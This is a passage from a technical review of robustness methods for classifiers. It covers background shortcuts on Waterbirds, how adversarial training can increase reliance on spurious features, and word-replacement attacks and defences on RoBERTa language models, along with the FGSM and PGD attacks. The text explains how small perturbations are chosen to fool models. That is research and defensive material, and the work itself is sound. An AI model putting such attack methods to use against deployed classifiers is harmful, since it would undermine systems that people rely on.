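| Core cue right | 855 | 45 |
| Core cue wrong | 95 | 5 |

The cues disagree in 140 pictures, and the background cue is correct in 95 of them. The best rule for this collection is therefore to follow the background whenever the cues disagree, which gives 95% accuracy. A model that uses only the core cue reaches 90%.

If the background predicts the correct label only 5% of the time, the first rule drops to 5% accuracy, while the core cue alone still gives 90%. Giving up the background therefore lowers accuracy by 5 points in the old setting and raises it by 85 in the new one. This reduces total mistakes if more than about one picture in 18 comes from the new setting, but a model used only in the old setting just becomes less accurate.

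Two earlier results on Waterbirds fit this prediction. Chang and colleagues' best combination lost a little accuracy on matching backgrounds, and Sadiku and colleagues' plausible counterfactuals slightly lowered overall accuracy.

### Why further core cues need not cost anything

Suppose a picture has three core cues, such as a swan's head, neck and wings, and each is independently right 90% of the time. A model that uses one cue is right 90% of the time. A majority vote of all three is right 97.2% of the time, because it fails only when at least two cues are wrong. If a reed hides one cue, a model that uses all three is still right 90% of the time if it guesses when the other two disagree, whereas a model that relied only on the hidden cue has to guess every time.

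Extra core cues also reduce the accuracy lost by ignoring the background. The best rule for all four cues follows the background only when the core cues disagree, and it reaches 98.6% accuracy. Ignoring the background now lowers accuracy by little more than one percentage point, instead of five. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real cues often fail together, as when a blurred photograph obscures both the head and the neck.

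In the 2026 revision of SS-CA, Chen and colleagues report higher in-distribution accuracy for eight of nine combinations of model and training set. The calculation predicts this increase, but the increase doesn't prove that the models learned more core cues, since Cutout also raised in-distribution accuracy by hiding random squares.

### Five kinds of robustness

"Robust" can refer to several different abilities, and each places its own demand on the model.

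| Change in the input | Example of a test | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| New background | Waterbirds, ImageNet-9 | little reliance on the background |
| New style | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | cues that do not depend on photographic texture |
| Missing parts | objects partly hidden | several core cues that each suffice |
| Random noise | pictures with added grain | cues that combine many pixels |
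| Deliberate alteration | adversarial examples | an output that no small change can shift far |

An adversarial example is a real input that someone has altered slightly to make the model misclassify it. In images, the change is often too small for people to notice.

A model that recognises swans only by the outline of the neck may do well on new backgrounds and on sketches, yet fail when a reed covers the neck. A model can also be almost immune to random noise but defenceless against a deliberate attack, even though both change pixels only slightly. Suppose a linear model receives a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values. Each value runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can choose each direction to lower the correct logit, for a total drop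 of 5.9. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out and the logit typically shifts by about 0.015.

Training on removal sets shows the model yet another kind of change, large ones in a few regions, while this attacker makes tiny changes everywhere. Gains under noise are therefore weak evidence of protection against attacks, and SS-CA's gains are also small. The revision's gain of about four points under Gaussian noise includes 3.2 points that the model also gained on unaltered pictures.

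### Resisting attacks can increase reliance on backgrounds

The standard defence against such attacks is adversarial training, which alters each training input so as to raise the loss and then trains the model to give the correct label anyway. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can make models rely more on spurious features. For linear regression on normally distributed data, they show that adversarial training minimises

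0.36 · σ² + (0.80 · σ + ε · ‖w‖)²,

where σ² is the ordinary squared error, ε is the size of the attack and ‖w‖ measures the size of the model's weights. If the attacker has a limit on the total Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. If the limit applies to each feature separately, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute weights.

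Suppose, for example, that a core feature and a background feature both equal the label, +1 or −1, in every training picture. A linear model with weights (1, 0) on these features then gives the same outputs as one with weights (0.5, 0.5), so their ordinary error is the same. An attack with a Euclidean size of 1.2 can shift the first model's output by 1.2, which is enough to reverse it, but can shift the second model's by only 0.85, which is not. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model, even though its output is 0 whenever the background feature is reversed, which makes it no better than chance on those pictures.

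When the attacker has a separate limit on each feature, both models are equally easy to attack, so spreading the weights has no advantage. Relying on the background helps only if it varies more than the core feature. If the background were +2 or −2, a weight of 0.5 on it alone would give the same outputs, and an attack could shift them only half as far.

Moayeri and colleagues checked this on 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with a Euclidean limit and ten with a per-pixel limit. On ImageNet-9, the gap in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the Euclidean models and five of the per-pixel models. One ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds no longer matched the class, while its ordinary counterpart lost 9.7%. On Waterbirds, the gap between matching and reversed backgrounds was larger in all ten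 Euclidean models and six of the per-pixel models.

Adversarially trained models were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar distortions to those pictures, their accuracy fell roughly in proportion to that loss. It fell further on ObjectNet, where the backgrounds and viewpoints are unusual.

A shortcut can even help against attacks, as long as it still holds in the test data. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most pictures in five CIFAR-10 classes red and most in the other five green. Accuracy under attack was higher when the tint was more reliable, provided the test pictures had the same tints.

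These experiments don't test removal, but the linear example suggests that its two aims could have opposite effects on robustness. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) removes the shortcut but makes the Euclidean attack easier. Spreading the weight over three equally reliable core features reduces the shift an attack can cause to 0.69, without using the background. Image networks are far more complicated, so this prediction needs testing.

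### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The search for a counterfactual explanation closely resembles the search for an adversarial example. Both can look for an altered input x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) + λ · (difference between the model's output for x′ and the desired output).

For this reason, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) calls one well-known type of adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which common methods for finding the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their solutions can differ when those conditions don't hold.

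Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two are different kinds of thing even though the same search method can find both. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual only has to get a different output from the original, and that output may be correct. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. For example, a perfect digit classifier would have no adversarial examples, but someone could still find the smallest change that makes it classify a 3 as a 9, because the changed image would really be a 9.

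Staying close to the original input matters more for an explanation than for an attack. Suppose a bank's model would grant a loan if the applicant earned more, and the explanation changes both salary and gender. The applicant might conclude that gender mattered even if the model doesn't use it. An attacker may prefer a larger change, because it often works on other models too.

Some removal sets produce adversarial examples under Freiesleben's definition. The picture without the swan's neck and two patches of water still shows a swan, but the model predicts "goose". This misclassified picture is close to the original if distance means the number of changed regions. In that case, training on it with the label "swan" is adversarial training against an attacker who can only blank out regions. This training does not ensure robustness against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly.

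### Attacks on text

Luu and Inoue (2023), in *CAT*, use output-flipping changes to defend language models. Their method, Counterfactual Adversarial Training, replaces words instead of removing them:

1. Select about 1,200 training texts on which the model is least certain.
2. Rank the words in each text by attribution and mask the most important one.
3. Let a language model suggest a replacement with the same part of speech and the same positive, negative or neutral tone.
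4. Continue with the next most important word until the prediction changes.
5. Fine-tune the model on the selected texts and the altered ones, all with their original labels.

For example, if replacing "Spielberg" with "Cameron" in a positive film comment changes a model's prediction, the altered comment keeps the label "positive".

Luu and Inoue applied this to two RoBERTa models, one trained on MNLI for natural language inference and one trained to classify the sentiment of tweets. They used the same word-replacement procedure to attack the models. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning. The last row is the average of the accuracies they published for four other inference datasets and six other sentiment datasets.

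| Measure | Inference | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new texts from the same source | 90.01 → 91.44 | 74.20 → 77.15 |
| Accuracy on the sample used for attacks | 90.35 → 90.16 | 74.36 → 75.57 |
| Accuracy on that sample under attack | 9.65 → 15.12 | 22.96 → 41.92 |
| Predictions changed by the attack | 97.99 → 89.75 | 96.53 → 59.95 |
| Average accuracy on other datasets | 60.5 → 60.9 | 69.1 → 70.5 |

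Accuracy on ordinary texts barely fell, but protection against the attack was limited. The attack still changed nine in ten of the inference model's predictions and six in ten of the sentiment model's. Accuracy under attack is also hard to interpret, because the attack searches for any change of prediction and can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

The test favours the method because the training examples came from the same procedure as the attacks. Luu and Inoue don't specify whether they searched for new attacks against the fine-tuned models or reused those found against the originals, which would be easier to resist. They also compared the fine-tuned models only with the originals, not with a model fine-tuned on the 1,200 uncertain texts alone, so it isn't clear how much the altered texts contributed to the gains.

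The labels may be less reliable for natural language inference than for sentiment. Replacing "eating" with "drinking" keeps the part of speech and the neutral tone, but it can turn a true hypothesis into a contradiction. Keeping the original label would then train the model on a wrong label.

### Reusing unfinished counterfactuals

In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues search for counterfactuals during training and use both the finished and unfinished ones. The search starts from a training example, such as a rejected loan application, and uses gradient descent to change its features until the model predicts a target class, such as "loan provided". (Hase and colleagues also used the name "counterfactual training", but for an unrelated method that trains on texts with most tokens missing.)

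The early steps change the application only slightly. The last version in which no feature has changed by more than a set limit serves as an adversarial example and keeps the label "loan withheld". The finished counterfactual x′ serves a different purpose. The method compares it with a real example x⁺ of the target class t, using the loss

L = −ln p_y(original) + λ₁ · [z_t(x′) − z_t(x⁺)] − λ₂ · ln p_y(unfinished) + λ₃ · [z_t(x′)² + z_t(x⁺)²],

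where z_t is the logit of the target class. The second term trains the model to give real approved applications a higher logit than artificial ones. Later searches then have to produce more realistic applications to reach the target class. The last term keeps the logits from growing without limit.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested small networks on four artificial datasets, four tables of census, housing and credit data, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They used two standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The first changes every feature once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raises the loss. The second does this in many smaller steps while keeping the total change to each feature within a limit. They used 40 steps of 0.01 and limits of up to 0.1, which is a twentieth of the range of the MNIST pixels (−1 to 1).

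On the artificial data, the attacks hardly affected any model. On the other five datasets, Altmeyer and colleagues report much higher accuracy under both attacks than with ordinary training, where accuracy in some cases fell almost to zero. They show these results only as curves, without exact figures. Using only the unfinished counterfactuals or only the finished ones also helped, but the full method gave the most consistent protection. This comparison is useful because the version with only unfinished counterfactuals is itself a form of adversarial training.

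Accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially on only one dataset, Give Me Some Credit, which records whether borrowers got into financial difficulty. The ordinarily trained model also lost accuracy especially fast under attack on that dataset. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that meaningless associations had inflated the ordinary model's accuracy. The loss may simply be another case of the trade-off in the 90% and 95% example.

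The results for counterfactual size are more mixed. For the digits, the total change needed to reach another class was 41% larger than with ordinary training, as expected if the model is harder to fool, but on one credit dataset it was 27% smaller. The search also favours changes that match what the model has learned about a class, so these sizes do not measure the smallest change an attacker would need.

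Altmeyer and colleagues do not claim to match the best robust networks. Their experiments don't show how the method would work on photographs, because the networks' inputs were mostly short lists of numbers, along with some small pictures of digits.

### The missing test with removal sets

Both methods change features instead of removing them, so their results don't carry over directly to removal sets. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues tested changes such as new backgrounds, new styles and noise. None of these experiments included a strong adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the model and its defence.

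An adaptive attack matters because a defence can stop a standard attack without removing the weakness behind it. Moayeri and colleagues say that attackers generally have the upper hand over defences. An adaptive attacker would search again after the model had been trained on removal sets, choosing both the regions to remove and the fill, and would separately try small changes to every pixel. Running the same attacks on a model trained with random regions removed would show whether the choice of regions in training gives any protection.
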